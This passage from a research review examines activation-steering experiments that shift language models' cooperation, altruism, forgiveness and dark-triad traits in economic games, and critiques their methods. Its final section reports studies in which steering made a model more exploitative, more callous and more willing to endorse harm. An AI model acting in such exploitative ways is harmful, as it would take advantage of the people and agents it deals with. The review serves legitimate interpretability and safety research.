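| Never cooperates | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Cooperates in 44% of rounds | 3.88 | 1.68 | 5.56 |

Over ten rounds against a constant defector, the agreeable model would serve almost 9 extra years, so it is exploitable. But always defecting is not the best strategy against it. Its median troublemaking rate is zero, so a constant cooperator would serve only 1 year per round, compared with 1.68 for the constant defector.

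In the third set-up, both players were steered models that could talk to each other. Two agreeable players served 60% fewer years than two unsteered ones. The joint total for a round is 2 years if both players cooperate, 5 if only one does and 6 if neither does. For the agreeable pair's average to be 40% of the unsteered pair's, the agreeable pair must have averaged between 2 and 2.4 years per round, and the unsteered pair between 5 and 6.

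The unsteered players must have both defected at least three times as often as they both cooperated to average 5 years or more. For the agreeable players to average 2.4 years or less, they must have both cooperated in at least 87% of rounds. The largest fall the payoffs allow is from 6 years to 2, or 67%, so steering produced most of the possible reduction.

The model was also unusually uncooperative before steering. If two players instead each cooperated in 70% of rounds, like the unsteered Llama, and chose independently, they would average 0.49 × 2 + 0.42 × 5 + 0.09 × 6 = 3.62 years together. Even perfect cooperation would reduce that total by only 45%, so a smaller percentage reduction in a replication with Llama wouldn't necessarily mean that the vector was weaker.

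Players steered toward agreeableness or conscientiousness had the best joint totals but the worst personal scores, which Ong and colleagues calculate as the difference between a player's own years in prison and the opponent's. Two equally agreeable players each get little more than a year per round, but an agreeable player loses to one that takes advantage of it. This is an obstacle to using such a vector in practice, because a company that deploys an agent usually doesn't choose the agents on the other side.

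Cooperative models can avoid this trade-off, though. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had pairs of unsteered models play 50 rounds. When they had to answer without reasoning first, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated with one another in every round. Paired with Llama-3-8B, which nearly always defected, all three switched to defection almost immediately. They got the full benefit of cooperation with each other and were barely exploited. A fixed agreeableness vector seems to weaken this tendency to defect in response to defection.

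### What the agreeableness result leaves open

Ong and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one payoff matrix and that the effect may differ in other models. They also chose the coefficient of 3.5 "to maximize the steering effect". That is reasonable for testing whether steering can work at all, but it means the medians reflect strong steering, and there is no dose-response data to show how much effect weaker steering would have.

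The paper cites earlier work in which persona prompts changed how cooperative models were, but it reports no persona-prompt condition of its own. The researchers could easily have added one by putting the sentences used to derive the steering vectors into the game prompt. Without that comparison, the experiment can't show that steering has any effect that prompting wouldn't.

They also don't report a measure of coherence or capability. The sample responses contain some clear mistakes. The agreeable model described cooperating as a risk of "an extra year in prison", but cooperating with a defector adds two years compared with defecting. The unsteered model also made a mistake, giving its sentence as one year if its bluff succeeded, when it would be zero. A few samples can't show whether steering made the model worse at reading the payoffs. If it did, some of the extra cooperation could be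 the result of those errors rather than of kindness.

### Steering one feature at a time

In *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, Chojnacki (2025) steers Gemma-2B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with individual sparse autoencoder features, such as one that activates on words about sacrifice. These features represent concepts in text rather than personality traits, but some sound relevant to cooperation.

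He also disguises the game as an investment choice. The model and a partner each choose "project green" or "project blue". They earn 5 dollars each if both choose green and 3 dollars each if both choose blue. If they choose differently, the one who chose blue gets 7 dollars and the other gets nothing. Green therefore means cooperate and blue means defect. The index of conflict from earlier is (5 − 3)/(7 − 0) = 0.29, lower than the 0.4 for the prison version, so the players' interests clash more sharply here.

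In a preliminary experiment, Chojnacki ran 250 games with Mixtral 8x7B, without steering, at a temperature of 0.1, which allows only a little randomness in the choice of each token. Against a partner that always cooperated, the model defected in about 20% of rounds in some games and about 80% in others, with the same prompt. Anyone who judged steering from a few complete games could mistake this variation for an effect of the steering vector.

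For the steering experiments, he therefore gives the model every possible history of the first three rounds instead of letting it play them. Each round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4³ = 64 histories. After each one, he reads the model's probabilities for "blue" and "green" as the next token, which would be its choice in round four. The defection rate is the average probability of "blue" over all 64 histories. Without steering, it was 55% for the two Gemma models and 70% for Llama.

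In Gemma-2B, he tried all 2,339 features that were active on at least one token of the prompt, once in each direction, for a total of 2,339 × 64 × 2, or almost 300,000, predictions. He chose steering strengths at which "green" and "blue" together kept nearly all of the probability. This is at least a basic check on coherence, because even slight steering with some unrelated features made the model predict a word that had nothing to do with the game.

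The table gives the defection rate with some of the notable features added or subtracted.

| Feature | Model | Added | Subtracted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Gemma-2B | 80% | 4% | 76 |
| Green | Gemma-2B | 23% | 95% | 72 |
| Blue | Llama-3-8B | 81% | 27% | 54 |
| Environment | Llama-3-8B | 42% | 95% | 53 |
| Environment | Gemma-2-2B | 34% | 84% | 50 |
| Sacrifice | Gemma-2B | 22% | 69% | 47 |
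| Change | Gemma-2B | 47% | 84% | 37 |
| Good/bad faith | Llama-3-8B | 47% | 75% | 28 |
| Trust | Gemma-2B | 47% | 50% | 3 |

The label "sacrifice" is a simplification, because the feature also activates on words about hope and victims and on sentences that oppose violence. For individual histories, the defection rate often rose and then fell as the steering got stronger.

Chojnacki considers "good faith/bad faith" the most promising feature for making agents safer, because it has a single clear meaning and its effect is close to monotonic for every history. He reports in the abstract that it lowers defection by 28 percentage points, but that figure is the gap between steering in one direction and steering in the other. Compared with the unsteered rate of 70%, steering lowers defection by about 23 points. The other 5 points come from steering in the opposite direction, which raises defection.

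It is unclear whether adding the good-faith feature lowers or raises defection. The main text gives 47% defection with the feature added and 75% with it subtracted, as in the table, but the appendix gives the two figures the other way round. The feature's label doesn't resolve the discrepancy, because the feature activates on both good faith and bad faith. The figures for "trust" are also reversed, but they differ by only 3 points, so the reversal hardly matters. Anyone using the good-faith feature would have to test the sign first, or risk raising defection.

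Steering with the "trust" feature did almost nothing, even though the feature has a single clear meaning and trust seems central to the prisoner's dilemma. A feature's label is therefore not a reliable guide to how steering with it will change play. Chojnacki notes that the feature isn't active on the game prompt, but this can't be the whole explanation, because steering adds the feature's direction to the residual stream whether or not it was already active.

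Measuring only the next token also has a drawback, because the model can't reason before it chooses. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that this can reverse the result. When prompts asked Llama-3-70B to reason step by step, its next-token probabilities favoured cooperation by 82% to 18%. But when two copies of the model played each other using step-by-step reasoning, they defected almost every time. (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos at one point describe the score from these games as full cooperation, but by their own definition it means mutual defection.) The comparison isn't perfect, because the two sets of prompts had different formats. Still, a steering effect on the next token may not persist when the model reasons before choosing.

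### Does the vector favour cooperation or just a word?

The features with the largest gaps in Chojnacki's table for Gemma-2B are "blue" and "green", which he includes as a sanity check. A direction for the word "green" unsurprisingly makes the model more likely to write "green". But it also lowers the measured defection rate from 55% to 23%, almost exactly as much as "sacrifice" does, and that drop is not a sign that the model became more generous.

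The problem is that green always means cooperate in this experiment. A simple model makes it clearer. Let $D$ be how strongly the model leans toward defecting, and $W$ how strongly it leans toward the word "blue" over the word "green". Then

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{defect})}{P(\text{cooperate})} = D + kW$$

where $k$ is 1 if "blue" means defect and −1 if "blue" means cooperate. Since Chojnacki only uses $k = 1$, he can only observe the sum $D + W$. A vector that lowers $W$ gives the same result as one that lowers $D$.

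Suppose the unsteered model has $D = 0.2$ and $W = 0$, which gives a defection rate of 55%. If a vector lowers $W$ by 1.5 and does not change $D$, the defection rate falls to 21%, close to the result for "sacrifice". If the two projects swapped names, the same vector would raise the defection rate to 85%. Running both versions and averaging the log-odds would cancel $W$ and leave only $D$.

The "environment" feature may be an example of this. Chojnacki presents it as an unexpected concept that works in both model families. But "green" also means environmentally friendly, and adding the feature made the model choose "project green" more often. The simplest explanation is that the feature makes the model more likely to pick the word "green". If so, it would increase defection if green were the selfish option. The same could be true of "sacrifice" or "good faith", although their link to a colour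 is much less obvious.

Ong and colleagues' study has a less obvious version of this problem. The model answers "cooperate" or "defect", and they describe agreeable people as "cooperative, polite, kind, and friendly". An agreeableness vector could easily make the word "cooperate" more likely in any text, even text unrelated to the game. Their evidence is somewhat less vulnerable to this problem because the model reasoned before answering and adjusted to its opponent. But the reasoning was also steered, so it isn't independent evidence of a changed disposition.

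Experimenters can easily prevent a model's preference for one letter or for the first option from being mistaken for cooperation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), a study of unsteered models, labels the options with neutral pairs of letters such as J and F, picks a pair at random for each trial and shuffles the order of the options in every round.

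### Later tests with other models and payoffs

The labels affect play even without steering. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos gave their four models the same prisoner's dilemma with different wording. Each player scored 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector scored 5 and the other player scored 0.

| Cooperation rate of the first player | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
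|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game named, options "Cooperate" and "Defect" | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral description, same options | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same, with rescaled payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Options renamed "Circle" and "Square" | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models almost always cooperated when one option was named "Cooperate", but on six randomly generated dilemmas with neutral labels, they cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time. Much of these models' apparent cooperativeness is therefore a response to the word itself. Any steering experiment that keeps the labels "cooperate" and "defect" has a baseline that depends on them.

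Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also steered Llama-3-8B, but with a direction derived from game histories rather than a personality trait. The direction is the mean difference between activations on histories in which both players had kept defecting and histories in which the opponent had kept cooperating. They added it at three layers and read the next-token probabilities.

| Coefficient | Probability of cooperating |
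|---|---|
| −5 | 0.5% |
| 0 | 39.3% |
| +5 | 50.9% |
| +10 | 82.1% |
| +15 | 97.4% |

Cooperation changed fairly smoothly with steering strength, a dose-response relationship that Ong and colleagues' experiment lacks. The text was still fluent at −5, but had visibly deteriorated by +10 and collapsed into repetition at 20 in either direction. The model therefore almost always defected while its text was still fluent, but cooperated reliably only once its text had begun to deteriorate. Steering by −5 also changed cooperation far more than steering by +5. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos claim that their account explains why Sun and Zhang's altruism vector works better in the positive direction, but their own figures show the opposite pattern.

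They got cleaner control by clamping, which sets the amount of the direction in an activation to a fixed value instead of adding to whatever is there. For a direction $v$ of length one, the new activation is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v + c\,v$$

Clamping with $c = 0$ is the directional ablation described earlier. Clamping at only one layer and only the last token raised the probability of cooperating from 0% at $c = -30$ to 92.5% at $c = 30$. The probability rose at each of the 20 values tested, and the text stayed fluent throughout. Ordinary steering along three random directions had only erratic effects, so the increase isn't just an effect of disturbing the model.

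The original direction works very well, but repeating the extraction didn't reproduce it. Three new sets of prompts gave three nearly identical vectors that were almost perpendicular to the original, and clamping along a new vector never raised cooperation above 51%. This matters to anyone looking for a cooperation direction in another model, because a standard method can produce a stable vector that is the wrong one.

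The "cooperation" direction also has odd effects in other games. In the stag hunt, both players do best if they both hunt a stag, but a player who isn't sure of the other can safely hunt a hare alone. Adding the direction made the model choose the hare more often. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos take this as evidence that the direction encodes more than the word "Defect", since the stag hunt uses other words. That inference is reasonable, but a direction that represented cooperation should favour the stag. In two further games, the direction gave no graded control at strengths that kept the text readable.

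Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) control for the word problem more carefully in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*. They use all 144 games in which two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes without ties, one of which is the prisoner's dilemma. Their steering direction represents how strongly the payoffs favour one action. Before steering, they remove the part of it that points toward an answer letter, and they present every game in four counterbalanced forms. The vector therefore can't directly push the model toward a letter, and any leftover preference for one would largely cancel out across the four forms.

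With these controls, strengthening the direction shifted preferences in some models but not in others. Ferraz and colleagues also instructed the models to, for example, avoid inequality or maximise their own payoff. A simple classifier could identify the instruction from a model's activations almost perfectly, but whether the instruction changed the model's choices depended on the instruction and the model. The base and instruction-tuned versions of the same Qwen2.5 model made nearly identical choices, but the internal signal predicted choices beyond what the payoffs already explained in the tuned version only. Two models that play similarly may therefore not both respond to the same kind of steering.

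In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested more models and more realistic situations, but they steered emotions such as anger and joy instead of traits. They wrote over 2,000 prisoner's dilemma scenarios based on the board game Diplomacy and on everyday occupations. They also wrote scenarios for six other games, and removed emotional wording from the answer options. Steering changed the models' decisions, but the changes were often unstable. Some models barely responded, and others moved in the opposite direction from what human behaviour would suggest.

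Part of the problem may be that the vectors didn't always produce the intended emotion. Lin and colleagues checked this by steering Qwen2.5 models one layer at a time and asking them to pick a label for their current state. With a coefficient of 1, the anger vector made "anger" the most likely label at 20 of 88 layers, while the fear vector never made "fear" the most likely label. The games used a stronger intervention, steering several layers at once, so this check may understate the vectors' effect there. Ong and colleagues didn't report a similar check for agreeableness. Without one, it is hard to know whether a weak result in a new model means that the trait doesn't affect play or that the vector didn't produce the trait.

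## Does an altruism direction change sharing, trust and public-goods contributions?

In games about money, the model answers with a dollar amount, so a vector can't succeed just by making the word "cooperate" more likely, as it could in the prisoner's dilemma experiments. It could still succeed by making large numbers more likely, or by making the model write "50" wherever that is an option, so these games need their own controls.

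Altruism, a facet of agreeableness, is the trait that researchers have most often steered in these games. Most of the evidence comes from two studies of small open models. Both found that steering toward altruism makes a model part with more money, but their results differed for steering away from it.

### From moral dilemmas to dollars

Sun and Zhang added their altruism vector, built from answers to moral dilemmas, to Qwen 2.5-7B while it played six one-round games: the dictator, ultimatum and trust games, the prisoner's dilemma, the fishing game and the reparation game (which they call the Apology Game). Qwen gave a decision and a brief justification. GPT-4.1-mini extracted the decision and separately rated the response for altruism from 0 to 100.

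Sun and Zhang first compared the vector with persona prompts. Each game came with one of five altruistic instructions, one of five self-interested ones, or none, and they collected 50 responses per game for each version. The altruistic instructions raised both the ratings and the projection onto the vector. The self-interested ones gave much the same results as no instruction. Sun and Zhang suggest that Qwen may be selfish by default, or that the vector may represent altruism but not its opposite.

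Steering gave a similarly lopsided result. In the dictator game, Qwen gave away $15 on average without steering and $55 with a steering coefficient of 3. Its offers in the ultimatum and Apology games rose too. At $55, the recipient gets more than Qwen keeps, so the vector pushed Qwen past an equal split. That fits the paper's definition of altruism, which allows for a cost to the giver.

Negative coefficients down to −2 made Qwen only slightly more selfish, and below −2 its dictator and ultimatum offers went up again. The offers started low, so they couldn't fall far, but that doesn't explain why they rose. They may have risen because strong steering makes the choice more random. A model that picked any amount from $0 to $100 with equal probability would give $50 on average, so even partly random choices would raise an average of $15. Sun and Zhang did find that answers became less coherent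 at large coefficients in both directions.

The model's vocabulary changed in the expected direction throughout.

| Average uses per response | Coefficient −3 | 0 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "utility" (dictator game) | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| "payoff" (Apology Game) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.06 |
| "kind" | 0 | 0.02 | 1.1 |

At −3, then, Qwen wrote more like someone maximising a payoff, even though its dictator offers had started to rise again.

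Sun and Zhang tracked dollar amounts under altruism steering only in the dictator, ultimatum and Apology games. The fishing game would have been a useful control, because an altruistic player catches fewer fish, whereas a vector that simply favoured large numbers would have made the model catch more.

### Sounding generous, sounding forgiving

In the Apology Game, the judge's altruism rating tripled between coefficients of 0 and 5, while the amount the model paid rose by only 50%. These increases aren't directly comparable, because a rating has no natural unit. A judge might reasonably consider a rise in payment from $50 to $75 a huge moral improvement. But nobody could work out the change in payment from the change in rating, because the judge also reads the justification, which steering fills with kind words.

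The forgiveness vector has a more serious mismatch. Sun and Zhang built it by contrasting advice to give people second chances with advice to hold them accountable. They tested it in eight scenarios based on five games, with coefficients from −3 to 3.

| Game | What the model knows | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game (two versions) | Agent 2 previously returned nothing, and apologised in one version | How much to send |
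| Iterated prisoner's dilemma (three versions) | Agent 2 has defected, and in two versions has since apologised or cooperated twice | Cooperate or defect |
| Costly punishment | Each agent received $25 from a shared pool, and Agent 2 took another $15 | Whether to pay $5 to make Agent 2 lose $15 |
| Partner choice | Agent 2 treated other players fairly in 8 of 10 games, Agent 3 in 2 of 10 | Which partner to invest with, and how much |
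| Allocation between partners | Agent 2 has returned half of the tripled investment, Agent 3 nothing | How to invest $100 across the two |

Steering toward forgiveness raised the judge's forgiveness ratings in every game, but the model's choices became less forgiving in the trust, punishment and partner-choice games. In the trust game, this may be because the strongly steered model wrote about "rebuilding confidence" and sent around $30 as a cautious first step. Without steering, it tended to sympathise with Agent 2's difficulties and focus on what it could gain by investing.

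A player who sends $30 may still be forgiving. Someone can forgive a friend who never repaid a loan and still lend less the next time, so the trust game tests prudence along with forgiveness. Partner choice is an even weaker test of forgiveness, because Agent 3 cheated other players, not the model. If a fair share is half of the tripled money, each dollar invested returns an average of $1.20 from Agent 2 and $0.30 from Agent 3, so a sensible investor would choose Agent 2 no matter how forgiving they were.

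Steering toward forgiveness made the model more willing to punish, and this result is harder to explain away. Punishing goes against both the trait and the model's own financial interest, since paying the $5 doesn't recover any of the $15 and there is no later round in which the punishment could deter Agent 2. The judge's ratings alone would not have revealed this effect.

These results come from steering a single model. GPT-4.1-mini selected the responses used to build the vectors, rated the game responses and extracted the decisions. Sun and Zhang acknowledge that this could introduce circularity and shared biases, and suggest using human raters or a different judge. Extracted dollar amounts are easier to check than altruism ratings, which is another reason to give the amounts more weight.

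### Expectations of other players

To separate generosity from trust in other players, Sun and Zhang built more vectors for the expectation that other people will be altruistic or forgiving. They derived these by contrasting optimistic and pessimistic predictions about others. They also rewrote the games so that the model had to predict, for example, how much Agent 2 would give it.

The expectation vectors changed these predictions more than the original altruism and forgiveness vectors did, and in the intended direction. Sun and Zhang conclude that the model represents its own altruism at least partly separately from other people's. This is plausible, although a vector made from predictions should work best on predictions anyway.

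If the separation holds, an agent's designer could adjust its kindness and its trust in others independently. But raising trust doesn't always make an agent more cooperative. If a selfish player in the fishing game expects the other player to catch 50 fish, it can catch 50 itself without the stock collapsing. If steering makes it more trusting, so that it expects the other player to catch only 20, it can catch 80. In the trust game, a selfish investor who expects a generous trustee will send more. Sun and Zhang measured changes in the model's predictions, so it is unclear how those changes would affect its own moves.

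### A direction taken from the dictator game

Zhang and colleagues derived their direction from the dictator game. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to divide $100 and reply with only a whole number. A generous persona prompt raised the average share it gave from 46.4% to 49.1%, and a selfish one lowered it to 22.1%.

They calculated these averages from the model's next-token probabilities instead of sampling many answers. They took the ten most likely tokens, kept the valid amounts and averaged them, weighted by probability. For example, if "50" had a probability of 80% and "0" had 20%, the average would be $40. The model could not reason before answering.

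To find the features behind the generous–selfish difference, they recorded the model's activations at the last token of each prompt, subtracted one set from the other, and measured how far the difference pointed along each sparse autoencoder feature. They repeated this with eight variations of the prompts, including endowments of $20, $70 and $128 and synonyms such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". They kept only features that were active in every pair and always pointed the same way. The strongest 2,048 made up 0.024% of all features across the model's 32 layers and were most common around layer 20.

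This only shows that the features differ between the two prompts, so Zhang and colleagues used activation patching to test the features' effect on giving. They ran the generous prompt but replaced the activations of the chosen features with those from the selfish prompt. If the features cause the difference in giving between the prompts, giving should fall toward 22.1%.

| Features replaced | Number | Average giving |
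|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 49.1% |
| All selected features | 2,048 | 30.5% |
| System 1 and System 2 features | 655 | 30.3% |
| System 2 features only | 328 | 38.8% |
| System 1 features only | 327 | 48.1% |
| Random unclassified features | 327 | 48.6% |

"System 1" and "System 2" are psychologists' terms for quick, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Here the labels only describe which tests activate a feature. System 2 features are relatively more active on problems that need several steps, such as school mathematics. System 1 features are relatively more active on tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive.

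Replacing all the selected features closes 18.6 of the 27 percentage points between the two prompts, or 69%. Zhang and colleagues say that both groups of features have substantial effects. The System 2 features clearly do, but replacing the System 1 features alone lowers average giving by only 1 point, compared with 0.5 for the random set. Replacing both groups together lowers it by 18.8 points, far more than the 11.3 points their separate effects add up to, so the two groups must interact. The System 1 features may matter mainly in combination with the System 2 features.

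Zhang and colleagues also looked at which output words each feature directly promotes. Patching features that promote words about how to divide the money, such as "zero", "half" and "split", changed giving substantially. Patching features that promote emotional words, such as "sorry" and "happy", had almost no effect.

The word problem also arises here, because one of the features most strongly promotes "split" and "50", and another promotes "zero" and "0", which are nearly the answers themselves. The activations come from the last token before the answer, when the number may already be largely determined. The difference in activations between the prompts could then reflect different answers as well as different attitudes. Varying the endowment helps, because 50 isn't half of $20 or $128, but it wouldn't rule out a feature that simply meant "half" or "nothing".

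The steering vector combined the 655 System 1 and System 2 features and was added while Llama answered the neutral prompt. Giving changed steadily as the coefficient rose from −3 to 3. Positive steering concentrated the probability on an even split, and negative steering moved it toward giving nothing.

### Trust, public goods and unrelated tasks

Zhang and colleagues then used the same vector in other games, with coefficients of 1 and −1. These included the ultimatum, trust and public-goods games, and dictator games in which each dollar given was worth $0.25 or $4 to the recipient. Positive steering generally made the model more prosocial, and negative steering made it more self-interested.

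In the trust game, the effect was large. The amounts below are for an endowment of $100, before the trustee returns anything.

| Steering | Investor sends | Investor keeps | Trustee receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away from generosity | $2.80 | $97.20 | $8.40 |
| None | $16.40 | $83.60 | $49.20 |
| Toward generosity | $43.20 | $56.80 | $129.60 |

Sending $25 would leave both players with $75 if the trustee returned nothing. The model sends $43.20, far more than it needs to equalise the payoffs, and would have to get back a third of the tripled money to break even. So steering might have made the model more confident that the trustee would pay it back or more willing to lose money. It might also have pushed the model toward sending about half of whatever it had.

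The unsteered model's behaviour fits this last explanation. Llama gave away almost half of its money in the dictator game, where it could get nothing back, but only 16.4% in the trust game, where the money tripled and the other player might return some. Someone who cared about the other player's payoff would have more reason to send money in the trust game. Llama may therefore give generously in the dictator game mostly out of a habit of splitting things evenly when a prompt asks it to "divide" them.

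The public-goods game had one round and the same incentives as the four-player example at the start, but each player had $20. Steering toward generosity raised Llama's contribution and steering away lowered it, though Zhang and colleagues show the full distributions of contributions without stating the averages. These changes mean the vector must do more than promote the number 50, which isn't a valid contribution when the endowment is $20.

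They also checked whether the vector changes numerical answers in general by asking three questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $12 together and the bat costs $10 more than the ball, so the ball costs $1. Steering hardly changed the answers, which suggests that it does not simply raise or lower every number.

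But puzzles with a single right answer are an easy test to pass, because the vector may barely affect an answer the model already gives almost every time. A change in log-odds that lowers an answer's probability from 50% to 18% would lower it only from 99% to 96%. Tasks without a right answer would make a better control.

Zhang and colleagues tested two tasks that don't involve another person, so pure altruism shouldn't affect the answers. In one, the model divided $100 between a safe asset and a risky one, and in the other, between money now and a larger sum in a year. They describe the results as consistent with research showing that people's preferences in different economic domains are correlated, which implies that steering changed these choices too. If so, the vector isn't specific to altruism, and may make the model more willing to part with money for any purpose or more inclined to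 split it.

### Why the two models responded differently

The dictator game is the clearest point of comparison between the two studies.

| | Sun and Zhang | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen 2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Source of the direction | Answers to moral dilemmas | Generous and selfish dictator prompts |
| Measured choice | Written decision with a justification | Next-token probabilities |
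| Giving without steering | $15 of $100 | 46.4% |
| Steering toward altruism | Up to $55 | Concentrates on an even split |
| Steering away from it | Weak, then reverses | Moves toward zero |

Llama starts so close to an even split that it has little room to become more generous. Steering away from altruism can lower Qwen's giving by only $15, compared with 46.4 points for Llama.

A low baseline isn't the whole explanation, because negative steering cut Llama's investment in the trust game by 83% even though it started at 16.4%, almost the same as Qwen's baseline as a dictator. The prompts used to build the vectors may also matter. Calling Llama selfish lowered its giving by 24 points, so the contrast with the generous prompt contains a lot of information about selfish play. Self-interested instructions barely changed Qwen's play, so Sun and Zhang's contrast may mostly distinguish altruism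 from ordinary behaviour, in which case subtracting the vector wouldn't necessarily produce selfishness.

Measuring choices by next-token probabilities is precise and needs no judge, but it leaves out any reasoning, and reasoning reversed the model's choice in Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's prisoner's dilemma. Written decisions are closer to how an agent would work in practice, but they vary between samples, and steering affects every word of the justification. Testing both models with both methods would show how much of the difference comes from the measurement.

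The vectors in the two studies also generalise in different ways. Sun and Zhang's vector carries over from moral dilemmas to dollar amounts, a big change of task. Zhang and colleagues' vector carries over to games with different incentives, but nearly all of their prompts give a sum to divide and ask for a single integer in reply. Sun and Zhang's result is therefore better evidence that a general altruism direction affects choices, while Zhang and colleagues have better evidence about which parts of the model produce the effect.

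*Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), a study of LLMs in the dictator game, notes that small changes to a prompt can significantly affect a model's decisions. Qwen's selfish baseline and Llama's generous one may therefore not hold under other prompts.

*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) also steered altruism in a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using autoencoder features and a probe direction. It measured altruism by whether the model accepted offers of 10 to 100 tokens out of 100 in the ultimatum game. This is a poor measure because a higher acceptance rate could mean either more altruism or more greed. An altruistic responder accepts a low offer to avoid hurting the proposer, while a selfish one accepts it to gain tokens. Only a responder who cares about fairness or wants to punish the proposer has a reason to refuse.

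### Steering gender instead of altruism

Ma (2026), in *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation*, steered the representation of the player's gender, rather than altruism, to try to change dictator-game choices. Llama-3.1-8B played a character with a stated gender and an age from 20 to 60, and could transfer up to $20. The prompt also varied whether the model could take money as well as give it, and whether the players would meet afterwards.

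He discarded trials in which the model miscalculated the final payoffs, leaving 571 of 1,000. In these, the model gave half of the $20 in 65% of cases and nothing in the rest, so it gave away about 32% of the money on average. That is well below the 46.4% that Zhang and colleagues found with a neutral prompt in the same model family, although the two games differ in several ways.

Ma first subtracted the average activations for male characters from those for female ones. He then removed the overlap with the directions for age, framing and meeting, so that the vector would represent gender alone. Finally, he kept only the part along the difference between giving $10 and giving nothing. He added this part at each of 31 layers with 61 coefficients, for 1,891 interventions with 1,000 trials each.

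For each intervention, Ma calculated how much a female character raised the log-odds of giving money. The effect was statistically significant in 320 cases and positive in 315 of those, including some interventions with negative coefficients. The correlation between the coefficient and the size of the effect was between -.05 and .05. Ma acknowledges that there is no clear pattern, but argues that researchers could still pick whichever intervention gives the effect they want.

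However, the results closely match what we would expect if steering did nothing. Without steering, the female effect was already 0.21, with a standard error of about 0.19, which is positive but not significant. If the true effect stayed at 0.21 throughout, about 22% of experiments of this size would find a significant positive effect by chance, and almost none would find a significant negative one. Ma found 17% and 0.3%. The number of usable trials also varied about as much as chance would predict. Its standard deviation across the interventions was 15.3, and random sampling alone would produce about 15.4.

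The choice of outcome may be part of the problem. Ma's formula adds the same vector for male and female characters, so it should most directly affect how much both of them give. His main measure is the gap between them, which could stay the same even if both gave more. Gender also had only a tiny influence along the decision direction, so the coefficient had little to amplify. Picking the best of the 1,891 interventions afterwards would mostly select for luck, unless it also worked in new trials.

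### Groups and repeated rounds

No published study seems to have used activation steering in a repeated public-goods game with several LLM players. Among the work discussed here, only Zhang and colleagues' experiment steers a model in a public-goods game. The game lasts one round, and the prompt doesn't describe how the other three players behave.

Suitable games for this test already exist. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) uses groups of three, in which each agent sees everyone's past moves and chooses whether to contribute or keep its money. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a shared resource that regrows between rounds. The stock never shrinks if everyone cooperates, but one round in which everyone defects can destroy it permanently. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) tries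 to steer a repeated public-goods game, but through information networks rather than activations.

In the public-goods game, players have 20 tokens per round, and each token contributed returns half a token to every player. The experimenters multiply the pool by five, which implies ten players. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends the round with 100 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. But if one steered agent contributes all 20 tokens and the others contribute nothing, it ends with 10 and they each end with 30.

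If only one agent in a group of ten were steered with a fixed altruism vector, the vector would keep pushing it to contribute, however often the others took advantage of it. Its losses might be worthwhile if the others started contributing in response, but they could also learn to rely on it and contribute even less. Steering all ten agents would avoid the exploitation but wouldn't show how a steered agent does among unsteered ones. Testing groups with one, five and ten steered agents over many rounds would help separate these effects.

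## What do dark-triad directions change, and what do they leave unchanged?

Steering a model toward altruism can make it easier to exploit. Steering it toward the dark triad should make it exploit others, but researchers have tested this mostly with questionnaires and written scenarios, and hardly at all with games.

The main study is *Exploitation Without Deception*, by Cameron Berg and Roshni Lulla. They steered Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with sparse autoencoder features and concluded that it became more exploitative and callous but no more deceptive. The evidence that exploitation increased is stronger than the evidence that deception stayed the same.

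### One model, six conditions

Berg and Lulla's first condition had no steering. Three more applied steering coefficients of 0.2, 0.4 and −0.4 to the features described earlier, which were chosen by contrasting the model's answers as a dark and a prosocial persona. Another condition used three different features, "Threats", "Narcissistic" and "Machiavellian concepts", which Berg and Lulla found by searching the feature labels. In the last condition, the unsteered model received a persona prompt describing it as "a deeply Machiavellian person".

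The dark persona mixed all three traits, so the contrast-chosen features give one general dark direction, not a separate direction for each trait.

In each condition, the model answered five sets of questions five times. The first two were questionnaires. The Short Dark Triad has 27 self-descriptions, and the other questionnaire measures empathy. Berg and Lulla wrote the third set, 12 scenarios about choices such as whether to claim credit for a team's work. The fourth set had 20 moral dilemmas about causing harm, half for a trivial benefit and half for a large one. The fifth was six rounds of a sender-receiver task, a small game about lying.

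| Condition | Scenarios (1–5) | Self-report (1–5) | Harm endorsed, trivial benefit | Harm endorsed, large benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.38 | 2.56 | 20% | 20% |
| Contrast-chosen, 0.2 | 1.60 | 2.72 | 18% | 40% |
| Contrast-chosen, 0.4 | 2.15 | 3.31 | 48% | 50% |
| Contrast-chosen, −0.4 | 1.33 | 2.51 | 40% | 36% |
| Label-chosen, 0.4 | 1.33 | 2.96 | 46% | 56% |
| Machiavellian prompt | 4.83 | 4.66 | 40% | 50% |

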